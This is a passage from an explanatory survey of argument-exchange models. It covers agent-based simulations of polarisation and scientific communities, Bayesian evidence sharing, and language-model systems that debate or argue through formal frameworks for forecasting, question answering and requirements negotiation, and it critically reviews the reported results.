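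But Kok and colleagues included another baseline, in which agents proposed every option they knew and never rejected any, and these agents did about as well as the ones who argued. Agents who could only propose and reject often rejected everything and ended with a utility of 0, so much of the benefit of arguing may have come from keeping proposals under consideration. Kok and colleagues point out that arguing still has an advantage that utility doesn't measure, since the dialogue records which proposals were clearly wrong.

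## Argument exchange in networks

In most of the debates described so far, every agent could hear everything anyone said. In a town or a scientific field, people talk to a few others at a time and forget much of what they hear. *Argumentative Agent-Based Models* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2025) surveys simulations of such populations. A program gives each agent its own stock of arguments, lets agents meet and exchange arguments over many rounds, and records what the population ends up believing. Many of these models use much simpler frameworks than Dung's. Each argument counts directly for or against the issue, arguments don't attack each other, and an agent's opinion depends on how many arguments it holds on each side.

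### How like-minded people make each other more extreme

In older simulations, agents told each other only their opinions and moved towards the average of what they heard. Averaging can't make any agent more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start. To explain how a population splits into two extreme camps, modellers therefore assumed that people also move away from those they dislike or disagree with. The evidence for this is weak. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) found no such repulsion in two studies, and people moved further towards an opinion the more it differed from their own.

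Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, showed that a population can split without any repulsion if its members exchange arguments. Each agent in their model keeps $S$ arguments in mind. Its opinion $o$ is the number for the issue minus the number against, divided by $S$, so it lies between −1 and 1. At each step:

1. The program picks a listener at random, then picks a speaker $j$ for listener $i$ with a probability proportional to $(1 - |o_i - o_j|/2)^h$. The exponent $h$ sets the strength of *homophily*, the tendency to talk to people with similar views. At $h = 0$ all speakers are equally likely.
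2. The speaker passes on one of its arguments, chosen at random.
3. The listener always adopts the argument. If it is new, the listener forgets the argument it has gone longest without hearing.

Suppose four residents are discussing whether to close the town centre to cars. Each remembers four arguments. Ines and Jonas each know three for the closure ($p$) and one against ($c$), and Karin and Leo know one for and three against. No two of them share an argument. Their opinions are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With $h = 4$, the discussion could go like this:

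| Step | Listener | Speaker | Chance of picking this speaker | Listener learns | Listener forgets | Listener's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines | Jonas | 89% | $p_4$ | $c_1$ | 1 |
| 2 | Jonas | Ines | 72% | $p_1$ | $c_2$ | 1 |
| 3 | Karin | Leo | 99% | $c_6$ | $p_7$ | −1 |
| 4 | Leo | Karin | 98% | $c_3$ | $p_8$ | −1 |

Without homophily, each of these chances would be one in three. After step 4, the chance that Ines or Jonas will ever listen to Karin or Leo is zero, so the split is permanent. Nobody ignored an argument or disliked anyone. If all four had heard and remembered all 16 arguments, they would know eight on each side and share an opinion of 0. (Here each resident's one dissenting argument happened to be the oldest, so it was the first to go. In another order, the split would take longer.)

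In one of Mäs and Flache's runs, 100 agents with very strong homophily ($h = 9$) each started with five arguments for and five against, so all their opinions were 0. After about 10,000 meetings, opinions were spread fairly evenly over the whole scale, and after 30,000 nearly everyone was at one end or the other. If the agents had averaged their opinions instead, none would have changed, since they all agreed from the start.

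Weak homophily is not enough to split the group. With 20 agents who each kept six arguments in mind, all runs ended in consensus when $h$ was below 3. At $h = 3$, one run in 500 ended in a complete split, and splits became more common as $h$ rose. Shorter memories also made polarisation stronger. An argument from the other side stays in mind for at least $S$ meetings, and during that time it keeps the agent moderate and more likely to meet opponents.

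The split is permanent only because the formula gives agents at opposite extremes exactly zero chance of talking. If that chance were even one in a million, consensus would be the only state that could last forever, though a group might take unrealistically long to reach it.

Mäs and Flache also ran an experiment with 96 people, who discussed in groups of eight where to build a leisure centre between two towns. Each participant received three arguments, two of them for the same town. They spent three rounds with people who leaned the same way, then four with people who leaned the other way. When they exchanged arguments, a measure of polarisation rose by about 1.7 points a round in the first phase and fell by about 2.75 a round in the second, which more than reversed the rise. When they exchanged only opinions, polarisation did not rise significantly.

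The experiment supports the claim that people become more extreme when they hear new arguments for their own side. It doesn't show that people left to themselves would split, because the experimenters decided who met whom. They also kept every argument on the screen so nobody could forget one, and gave everyone who leaned the same way the same counter-argument. Like-minded partners could therefore only give each other new arguments for the side they already leaned toward.

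### What agents forget and what they refuse to believe

An agent with limited memory can choose what to forget by an argument's strength or its fit with the agent's opinion, rather than by its age. *Argumentative Agent-Based Models* describes work by Singer and colleagues in which arguments differ in strength. Suppose an agent can remember four arguments and holds three in favour, of strengths 1, 2 and 3, and one against, of strength 2, giving a balance of +4. It then hears another argument against, of strength 3. If it forgets the weakest argument, the balance falls to 0. If it forgets the argument that fits its opinion worst, the balance is still +3. Groups that forget the weakest argument tend towards consensus, while groups that forget the worst-fitting one can split permanently, even without homophily. Singer and colleagues argue that the second policy is rational, since an agent that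 must forget something may reasonably keep a coherent set of arguments.

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, also do without homophily. Their agents know four arguments for the issue and four against, and believe some of them. An agent's opinion $o$ is the number of arguments it believes for the issue minus the number against, so it runs from −4 to 4. When a speaker's argument would raise the listener's opinion, the listener accepts it with probability

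$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta o}},$$

and when it would lower the opinion, the sign of $\beta o$ changes. With $\beta = 0$ the listener accepts half of all arguments, whatever they support. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an opinion of 2, it accepts 73% of the arguments that would raise its opinion and 27% of those that would lower it.

Does hearing both sides make such an agent more moderate or more extreme? If it hears all eight arguments at once, its opinion changes on average by

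$$2\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta o}{2}\right) - \frac{o}{2}.$$

The first term is the effect of the bias, which pushes the opinion away from neutral. The second pulls it back towards neutral, because an agent who favours the issue already believes most of the arguments for it and has more to learn from the arguments against it. For opinions near neutral, the sum is roughly $(\beta - \tfrac12)\,o$, so a balanced presentation makes agents more moderate when $\beta < 0.5$ and more extreme when $\beta > 0.5$.

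Banisch and Shamon compared this formula with an experiment in which 1,078 people in Germany read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity. The best fit overall was $\beta \approx 0.5$, at the boundary. It was lower for gas and biomass, and slightly above 0.5 for coal, solar, onshore wind and offshore wind. This could help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether balanced information polarises people.

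In the group simulations, agents met in random pairs. Without bias, 100 agents took about 5,000 rounds on average to settle. With $\beta$ between 0.25 and 0.4, the highest value in this test, they took fewer than 500. When $\beta$ was above about 0.1, they nearly always ended up unanimous at one extreme. Chance determined which extreme, since the arguments on the two sides were equally good. A slightly biased group can thus become unanimous and certain of one side even when the arguments don't favor it.

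Two opposed camps could form when the bias strength $\beta$ was above 0.5, and nearly always formed when it was above 0.8. The time they lasted grew exponentially with $\beta$, exceeding 10,000 rounds in one run with $\beta = 1.2$. The camps eventually dissolved because these agents always have some chance of accepting an unwelcome argument. According to *Argumentative Agent-Based Models*, Proietti and Chiarella likewise found that biased agents without homophily stay divided only if they apply the bias to every new argument.

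Banisch and Olbrich (2018), in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, left out this bias and studied homophily across several issues. In their model, one argument can bear on two issues, and agents listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. The population polarises on both issues when the same arguments favour both, but reaches consensus when the issues are only weakly related, because agents who disagree about one may be close enough on the other to keep talking.

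### When arguments can attack each other

*Argumentative Agent-Based Models* summarises a model by Gabbriellini and Torroni in which each agent has a Dung framework and, unlike the agents described above, can rebut arguments. The agents form close-knit groups, with few links between groups. In each round, an agent meets a neighbour and attacks one of the neighbour's arguments. If the neighbour trusts the agent, it adds the attack to its own framework. Otherwise, it replies with a counterattack. Each agent accepts the arguments in a complete extension of its framework.

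In one of Gabbriellini and Torroni's experiments, which used five arguments, some agents started with a framework whose only complete extension was $\{a,c,e\}$, and the rest with one whose only complete extension was $\{b,d\}$. Links between the groups reduced polarisation, and more agents converted to the first framework than to the second. But $\{b,d\}$ is also a complete extension of the framework that merges the two, so its supporters could have kept their position even after hearing everything. Gabbriellini and Torroni did not establish why these agents gave it up.

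Butler, Pigozzi and Rouchier combine private conversations with public meetings. In private, an agent moves towards opinions close to its own and away from distant ones, so an agent at 0.2 might move towards someone at 0.3 but away from someone at −0.9. In meetings, members take turns adding arguments to a public framework. The framework's grounded extension determines the verdict, and members adjust their opinions to it. Meetings of intermediate size and frequency improved consensus and the accuracy of opinions the most. When members also voted on the verdict, a simple majority rule tended to polarise them, while a two-thirds rule kept opinions more stable.

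This model assumes the repulsion that Takács and colleagues did not find. Mäs and Bischofberger compared repulsion with influence through arguments. They found that stronger homophily makes polarisation more likely when people influence each other through arguments, but less likely when people repel each other, because opponents then rarely meet. Someone designing a social network would therefore need to know which mechanism dominates before deciding whether to show users opposing views.

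### Scientists exploring rival theories

Scientists also hear from only some of their colleagues, and with them we can ask whether the group settles on the *right* answer. In a model by Borg and colleagues, also covered in *Argumentative Agent-Based Models*, each theory is a tree of arguments. Scientists explore it from the root, discovering arguments and attacks between arguments of rival theories. They share these discoveries with their contacts and decide which theory to work on by applying argumentation semantics to what they know.

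A scientist can switch to the weaker of two theories because they haven't found an argument that defends the better one. Suppose one theory consists of $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and its rival of $u_0$ and $u_1$. Argument $u_1$ attacks $t_1$, and $t_2$ attacks $u_1$. A scientist who hasn't found $t_2$ can defend only one argument of the first theory but both arguments of the second, so they switch to the second. A colleague who knows $t_2$ can defend all three arguments of the first theory and only one of the second. If the two are in contact, the first scientist may learn of $t_2$ before switching.

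In the simulations, better-connected communities were more likely to converge on the best theory, at least under certain conditions. Communities of deceptive scientists did worse than communities of honest ones, but they also did better with more links. The standard scientists used to compare theories also made a large difference.

Other models give different answers about the effect of links:

| Model | What scientists share | Effect of more links |
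|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | arguments and attacks they have discovered | more likely to find the best theory |
| "bandit" models | results of repeated trials with random outcomes | less likely to find it, if the problem is hard |
| Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, with gradual semantics | new arguments they have generated | opinions become more diverse up to a point, then less |

In bandit models, a few unlucky results can make the better theory look worse. In a dense network, everyone hears of these results quickly, so the whole community may abandon the theory and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some scientists keep working on the theory for longer. In Borg and colleagues' model, scientists are more likely to be misled by a missing defence than by bad luck, and more communication helps to supply that defence. This probably explains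 much of the difference in results, though the models differ in other ways too.

In the last model in the table, communities were less accurate when their opinions were more diverse, so accuracy was lowest with an intermediate number of links. In the bandit models, by contrast, diversity protects a community. Advice about how much scientists should communicate is therefore reliable only if it rests on the right assumption about what can mislead them.

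Bias can also lead to a wrong consensus. In the earlier model of scientists with myside bias, a large initial majority behind the weaker theory can win by producing a large number of arguments, many of them poor.

### Arguments as evidence with a known weight

Few of these models explain why a particular argument exists or how much it should count. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) bases both on the facts of a simulated world. The program first sets whether a hypothesis is true, then generates evidence with the probabilities given by a causal model of that world. Each argument is a piece of this evidence. Agents collect some of it, pass it on to their neighbours, never forget or double-count it, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. All agents know the correct causal model, so those with the same evidence always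 hold the same belief.

These agents can still disagree permanently, depending on what they choose to share. Suppose two jurors start with even odds that Alex is guilty, and each has three independent pieces of evidence:

| | Evidence | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | fingerprints (4 times as likely if Alex is guilty), motive (3 times as likely if guilty), clean record (2 times as likely if innocent) | 0.86 |
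| Juror 2 | alibi (4 times as likely if innocent), another suspect near the scene (3 times as likely if innocent), Alex left town (2 times as likely if guilty) | 0.14 |

Each juror shares only the best evidence for their own current view. Juror 1 mentions the fingerprints, which raise juror 2's belief to 0.4, and juror 2 mentions the alibi, which lowers juror 1's to 0.6. Neither has changed sides, so each still has the same best evidence and can only repeat it. If they shared everything, the evidence would balance and both would end up at 0.5.

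Assaad and colleagues found the same pattern among 50 agents who could all hear each other and who each started with one piece of evidence. When they shared evidence at random, they all reached the same belief. When they usually passed on whatever they had heard most recently, they also agreed, but later. When they shared only their best evidence, their beliefs stayed scattered, even though each agent was trying to be informative and had no homophily or bias.

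In 800 runs of the model, with a world that was symmetrical by design, group opinion usually moved further in the direction it already leaned. The shift was sharper in larger groups, up to 500 agents, and weaker in networks where arguments spread slowly. Becoming more extreme is often reasonable in this model. If a hypothesis is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to exist than equally strong evidence against it, so members who pool what they know will tend to find more evidence on the same side. Mäs and Flache's agents, by contrast, became extreme because they forgot the arguments against their view. One could tell the two cases apart in a real group by checking whether its members still know the other side's arguments.

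Assaad and colleagues criticise models like that of Borg and colleagues because the designer can set up the landscape of arguments however they like, so it's hard to know whether the results carry over to real debates. The objection is fair, and their own model avoids the problem, but its agents all know the true weight of every argument, so they can't disagree about how much an argument should count, the way the human and the machine did about the film. Assaad and colleagues plan to let agents hold different causal models, which they expect will make consensus much harder to reach.

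### Consensus, lasting division and agreement that comes too soon

Across these models, the following settings make each outcome more likely:

| Outcome | Settings that favour it |
|---|---|
| consensus | weak homophily, long memory, links between close-knit groups, sharing more than one's best arguments |
| long or permanent division | strong homophily with short memory, forgetting whatever fits worst, strong bias, sharing only one's best evidence |
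| unanimous agreement on a wrong or arbitrary answer | slight bias when the arguments are balanced, a large initial majority for the weaker theory among biased agents, dense networks when early results can mislead |

The settings that prevent division can thus make a group agree too soon. In another model covered by *Argumentative Agent-Based Models*, Stein and colleagues studied this trade-off in groups choosing the best of several options. Each subgroup starts out favouring a different option, and the arguments needed to identify the best one are scattered among the members. Stronger homophily slowed decisions but improved them, especially when the two best options were close. Temporary disagreement kept the groups from settling on an inferior option before members had shared enough arguments. This delay can help only if the subgroups still remember their arguments when they meet. In Mäs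 and Flache's model, strong homophily can prevent the subgroups from meeting at all, and by then the agents have forgotten the arguments they would need to exchange.

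## Language-model agents that argue through frameworks

The agents in those simulations took their arguments from random graphs or simulated worlds. Language models can write arguments about almost any question, and can judge which arguments attack or support each other and how strong each one is. Several recent systems build a framework from these judgements and use a semantics to compute the verdict, instead of asking a model to pick the winner, though the models still supply all of the semantics' inputs.

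### Combining forecasts from several models

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, apply this idea to predicting events. Each agent is a language model that builds a quantitative bipolar framework around a claim such as "UK inflation will rise by the end of the year":

1. It writes one reason for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one reason for and one against each of these.
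2. It gives each reason a base score. The claim itself starts at 0.5 or at a score that the model estimates.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, which determines the forecast.

Some agents rely on what the model learned in training. Others first retrieve five relevant article abstracts from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian* and use them when writing their reasons.

A program merges the agents' frameworks without the agents ever talking to each other. It must detect when two agents have made the same point in different words. It measures how similar two texts are on a scale from 0 to 1, and groups two arguments if they score at least 0.5 and both support, or both attack, the same target. The group's base score is the average or the highest of its members' base scores.

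One of the paper's examples has two agents. With details added, it looks like this:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Merged (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: wages are rising fast | 0.8 | | 0.8 |
| For: imports are getting dearer | | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Against: energy is getting cheaper | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Supports the energy point: oil output is growing | | 0.3 and 0.1 (two versions) | 0.2 |
| **Strength of the claim** | **0.80** | **0.29** | **0.66** |

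Agent 1 expects inflation to rise and agent 2 doesn't. In the merged framework, the two reasons for a rise have a combined strength of 0.88. The two versions of the energy point count as one objection with strength 0.56, so the claim's final strength is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.88 - 0.56) = 0.66$.

Grouping stops a point from gaining weight just because several models repeat it. But the definition of a group can contradict itself when there are three arguments. If the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third, the similarity between the first and third may still fall below the threshold. The definition then requires the first and third to be both in the same group and in different groups. The algorithm puts all three in one group, so its output doesn't always satisfy the definition, although the paper states a proof that it does.

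### Do more agents make better forecasts?

Gorur and colleagues tested six fairly small models, including Mixtral, Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended before the events in question. The questions came from two forecasting platforms, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. Some of the results were:

| Questions | Agents | Accuracy alone | Accuracy merged |
|---|---|---|---|
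| Good Judgment Open | Mixtral, Mistral | 70%, 71% | 74% |
| Good Judgment Open | Gemma-2, Llama-3 | 77%, 75% | 78% |
| Metaculus | Mixtral, GPT-4o mini | 74%, 74% | 76% |
| Metaculus | Mistral, Llama-3 (claim starts at 0.5) | 61%, 81% | 61% |

The first three rows use estimated scores for the claim. All four use average scores, one reason on each side and no newspapers. With the settings of the first three rows, 15 pairs of models and two sets of questions give 30 comparisons. The merged framework beat both of its agents in eight of them and did worse than both in seven. Gorur and colleagues conclude that merging can improve accuracy when the agents' reasons complement each other. That is true of some pairs, but the paper offers no way to tell in advance which ones.

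They report further gains from three agents, one using no newspaper, one using the *Guardian* and one using the *New York Times*. In the simple version, with one reason on each side, the full results don't show what the third agent adds. For example, when Mistral works without newspapers and GPT-4o mini uses the *Guardian*, accuracy on Good Judgment Open is 75% whichever of the six models uses the *New York Times*. The first two agents also reach 75% on their own if the program takes the highest base scores. Taking the average score and taking the highest often give different results for pairs, but they give identical results for every group of three. Either the third agent hardly ever changed a forecast, or the calculation contained an error.

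In the deeper version, the third agent clearly affects accuracy, sometimes for the worse. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 80%, and the lowest figure came from three agents that scored 78%, 72% and 68% on their own. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the models write irrelevant arguments in the second layer. But random errors alone would be unlikely to push accuracy on yes-or-no forecasts so far below 50%, so the merged frameworks probably also favoured one answer consistently.

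Newspapers helped more reliably on Metaculus, where Mistral rose from 61% to 79% with either source. On Good Judgment Open, Llama-3 fell from 75% to 44% in one setting with the *New York Times*. Some of the benefit may be hindsight, because the program retrieved articles published up to the day a question closed, and these could already report the event if it had happened.

Another type of agent used news abstracts as arguments, and a model only classified each one as supporting the claim, attacking it or doing neither. These agents scored between 29% and 49% on Good Judgment Open, so Gorur and colleagues left them out of the mergers. The researchers think the scores were too small because news abstracts rarely read like arguments.

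The experiments compare merged frameworks only with single agents. Averaging the agents' forecasts would be simpler and is a serious alternative. In the inflation example, it gives 0.55 and the same prediction. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue that designers of such groups have overlooked what information each agent receives. Giving agents different newspapers might therefore help even without a framework.

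### Choosing between rival answers

Gorur and colleagues' agents judge a claim they are given, while those in *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also propose the answers. Three copies of a model act as experts. Each gives its own answer to a question, and the experts then write arguments for and against the answers. Another copy, the orchestrator, gives every argument a base score. Each answer becomes the root of its own quantitative bipolar framework, and the program selects the answer with the highest final strength. It omits arguments that closely resemble earlier ones, so that paraphrases don't accumulate.

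The program can also delete a single attack or support and recompute the result. Suppose answer $A$ has a base score of 0.6, an objection of strength 0.5 and a supporting argument of strength 0.3. Under DF-QuAD, $A$ has a final strength of $0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. Answer $B$ has a base score of 0.5 and one supporting argument of strength 0.2, so it ends at 0.6 and wins. Without the objection, $A$ would rise to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$ and win. Someone checking the decision can therefore start with that objection.

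Jin and colleagues compared the system with the same model, GPT-4o mini, answering alone or by a majority of three votes, each with two different prompts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Best of the four baselines | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 500 | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6% | 88.2% |
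| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 56.4% |

Only the gain on TruthfulQA is clearly larger than chance would produce with this many questions. The majority vote is also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so the three votes varied little. The vote uses less computation than ARGORA, which makes further calls to the model to write and score the arguments. Jin and colleagues describe the two as matched in computation, but only the number of experts is the same.

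A better test of the graph itself is to compare the answer that had the highest base score with the answer that won once the arguments were taken into account. When the experts disagreed, the graph corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks, all except object placement. When all the experts give the same answer, the graph can't change it, however many objections it contains.

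In a final step, the orchestrator reads a compressed transcript of the discussion without the scores and rates its confidence in each answer. If the answer it rates highest differs from the current winner and its confidence is high enough, the program looks for a single attack or support whose removal would make that answer win. This step changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point under DF-QuAD. It also weakens the case for using a semantics, because it edits the graph to match the answer a model rated highest. The same model scored the arguments, so the check is hardly independent.

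Jin and colleagues also give a case study in which three experts, all using a 14-billion-parameter model, recognised an invented report of a ransomware attack as fake. The same model working alone accepted the report as real, as did two larger models. The case study covers only one report, and a system that labelled every report fake would also have passed.

### Negotiating what a system must do

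Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, use Dung's frameworks instead of quantitative ones. Their agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. One speaks for safety, one for efficiency, and the others for energy use, security and legal responsibility. Two agents at a time exchange proposals, critiques and refinements for up to three rounds. The system then turns the record into a graph by three rules:

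- a critique attacks the proposal it rejects;
- a refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces;
- a refinement attacks the critique it answers.

In the paper's main example, the agents discuss how long a self-driving car may take to combine the data from its sensors:

| | Agent | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | Safety | up to 500 milliseconds, to allow thorough checks | |
| $a_2$ | Efficiency | too slow; the limit must be 30 milliseconds | $a_1$ |
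| $a_3$ | Safety | a 30-millisecond fast path, with a slower check for anomalies | $a_1$, $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | Efficiency | the slower check must run in the background, with a fallback | $a_3$ |
| $a_5$ | Safety | fast path, background check and fallback | $a_3$, $a_4$ |
| $a_6$ | Efficiency | accepts this design | $a_2$ |

The agents have reached a sensible compromise, but the grounded extension, $\{a_1, a_5, a_6\}$, also includes the abandoned 500-millisecond limit, $a_1$. Nothing attacks $a_5$ or $a_6$, and together they defeat $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$. That removes both attackers of $a_1$, so the group formally accepts it too. The paper's diagram shows only $a_5$ and $a_6$ as accepted. Its text also includes $a_1$, described as a record of the original safety concern to be merged with $a_5$ in a later step.

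A simpler explanation is that the attack $a_5 \to a_1$ is missing. The final design replaces the original proposal as well as the first refinement, and adding this attack would remove $a_1$. The attack from $a_6$ also helps keep $a_1$ in, since without it $a_2$ would stand and defeat $a_1$. The efficiency agent therefore brings back the proposal it had objected to by accepting the compromise.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on five software projects with GPT-4o mini, and also ran a version that settled conflicts without a graph, by asking a model to combine the competing proposals according to priorities. This is the most direct comparison between using a framework and doing without one:

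| | With argumentation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of decisions, as rated by people (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 3.07 |
| Share of relevant regulatory clauses covered | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Similarity to the original requirements | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Average running time | 140 seconds | 55 seconds |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. Three raters judged whether the material explained why each requirement had survived, but they saw the graph and a summary of the steps for the system with argumentation, and only the final list for the other. Comparing the graph with the transcript or a written explanation would be fairer. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other. The system with argumentation is supposed to provide a full trail for each accepted requirement, but it could reconstruct a complete one for only 41% of them on average.

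The lower coverage may be due to chance, since the difference is not statistically significant ($p = 0.068$). Cheng and colleagues attribute most of it to proposals that later refinements replaced. But of the roughly nine attacks per graph, about 85% were critiques of proposals and only about 6% were replies to critiques, which is roughly eight critiques and fewer than one reply. Most rejected proposals were therefore probably defeated by a critique that has no reply in the graph. Some of those critiques may have been justified. In other cases, the agents may have answered the critique, but the model that extracted the arguments missed the answer. Cheng and colleagues expect better extraction to reduce the gap.

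The graphs contained no cycles because agents negotiated only in pairs, so grounded and preferred semantics gave the same result. An optional extra round lets agents from different pairs criticise each other's accepted proposals, which creates mutual attacks. With this round, coverage was 78.3% under the grounded extension, which accepts neither side of an unresolved conflict, and 86.2% when the system chose the preferred extension that best fitted the project's priorities.

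A language model can also look for conflicts between requirements from separate negotiations. The system adds an attack only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold that the designer sets. The system added no such attacks at the threshold used in the main experiments, but it added 18 in the self-driving project when the threshold was lower. So although the semantics is exact, the graph it evaluates depends on settings like this threshold.

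### When models debate without a framework

In the more common kind of model debate, agents read each other's answers and reply in ordinary language, and the system stops when they agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested how safe it is to stop at agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered questions with up to ten options each, drawn from eight subject areas of MMLU-Pro. After an initial round, the agents saw a summary of the others' reasoning in each of three more rounds and could revise their answers. Each agent also gave a probability for every option.

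All three agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions they had first disagreed on. A system that acts whenever its agents agree would act on all of these wrong answers. In the worst subject area, stopping at consensus gave an error rate of 32.1%.

Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to social reinforcement, since language models tend to adopt opinions presented to them. The 23.9% figure doesn't prove this, because the majority may already have been wrong on some of these questions before the debate. Debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a majority vote without debate. Debate can therefore raise overall accuracy while still turning some open disagreements into unanimous errors, which are harder to spot.

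Their remedy leaves the debate unchanged, averages the agents' probabilities, and keeps every option whose average is above a threshold. They set the threshold using separate questions with known answers, so that the remaining options include the right answer at least 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it, and if several remain, a person decides. For example, three agents may all favour option A but give it an average probability of only 0.7 and option B an average of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.15, both options remain, so a person decides despite the unanimous vote.

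At the last round, the agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 questions, including some on which they had agreed from the start. The method flagged 81.9% of these and missed about 106. The 81.9% figure doesn't measure how many correct agreements the method would also send to a person. Simpler rules, such as acting only when the top probability is high enough, caught about as many errors, but without the 95% guarantee. The guarantee applies only if the system fixes the number of rounds in advance, not if it stops as soon as a single option remains.

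### What a semantics does with faulty input

The inflation example shows how much the result depends on the models' judgements. The table changes one thing at a time in the merged framework, where the claim had a strength of 0.66:

| Change | Strength of the claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | rises |
| the model gives the wage argument 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 0.48 | doesn't rise |
| the model labels the wage argument as an objection | 0.24 | doesn't rise |
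| the program wrongly groups the wage and import arguments | 0.52 | rises |
| somebody adds a separate objection of strength 0.9 | 0.46 | doesn't rise |

DF-QuAD computes all these values correctly, but it cannot detect a wrong label or a missing objection, just as the grounded extension could not reveal the missing attack on the 500-millisecond limit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their evaluation to testing a constraint solver without checking whether the constraints are right. They did check 20 pairs of arguments by hand and found no false attacks produced by their rules. That check provides little evidence about missing attacks, which caused the problem in their own example.

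The graph does make such errors easier to find and correct. A person who reads that wages are an objection to rising inflation can see the mistake and reverse the arrow. Someone who doubts the wage score can work out that the forecast holds for any score above about 0.27, so they don't need to argue over whether it should be 0.7 or 0.8. ArgRE recomputes the accepted requirements in under a second after a person removes an attack. A model's own account of its decision doesn't allow this, because changing a stated reason might not change the answer.

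But the graph doesn't explain its inputs. It shows that a score of 0.8 decided the forecast, but not why the model gave that score. It also can't show an objection that none of the models raised, which is a particular worry when all the models are wrong. If three models share a misconception, they may all offer the same false argument. Grouping keeps the repetition from adding weight, but someone still has to supply the objection.

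None of these experiments shows whether a framework would reduce unanimous error, because none runs the same models on the same questions both in free-form debate and with a framework. ARGORA and the study of consensus both use MMLU-Pro, but with different models and samples, so their accuracies aren't comparable. Jin and colleagues left out earlier debate systems because they thought a fair comparison would require rebuilding and tuning each one. Cheng and colleagues compared their system with and without a framework, but they measured justification and coverage and did not ask experts whether the requirements were right. Forecasting would suit such a test because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Gorur and colleagues plan to study whether their agents forecast better if they exchange arguments the way the human and the machine did about the film.
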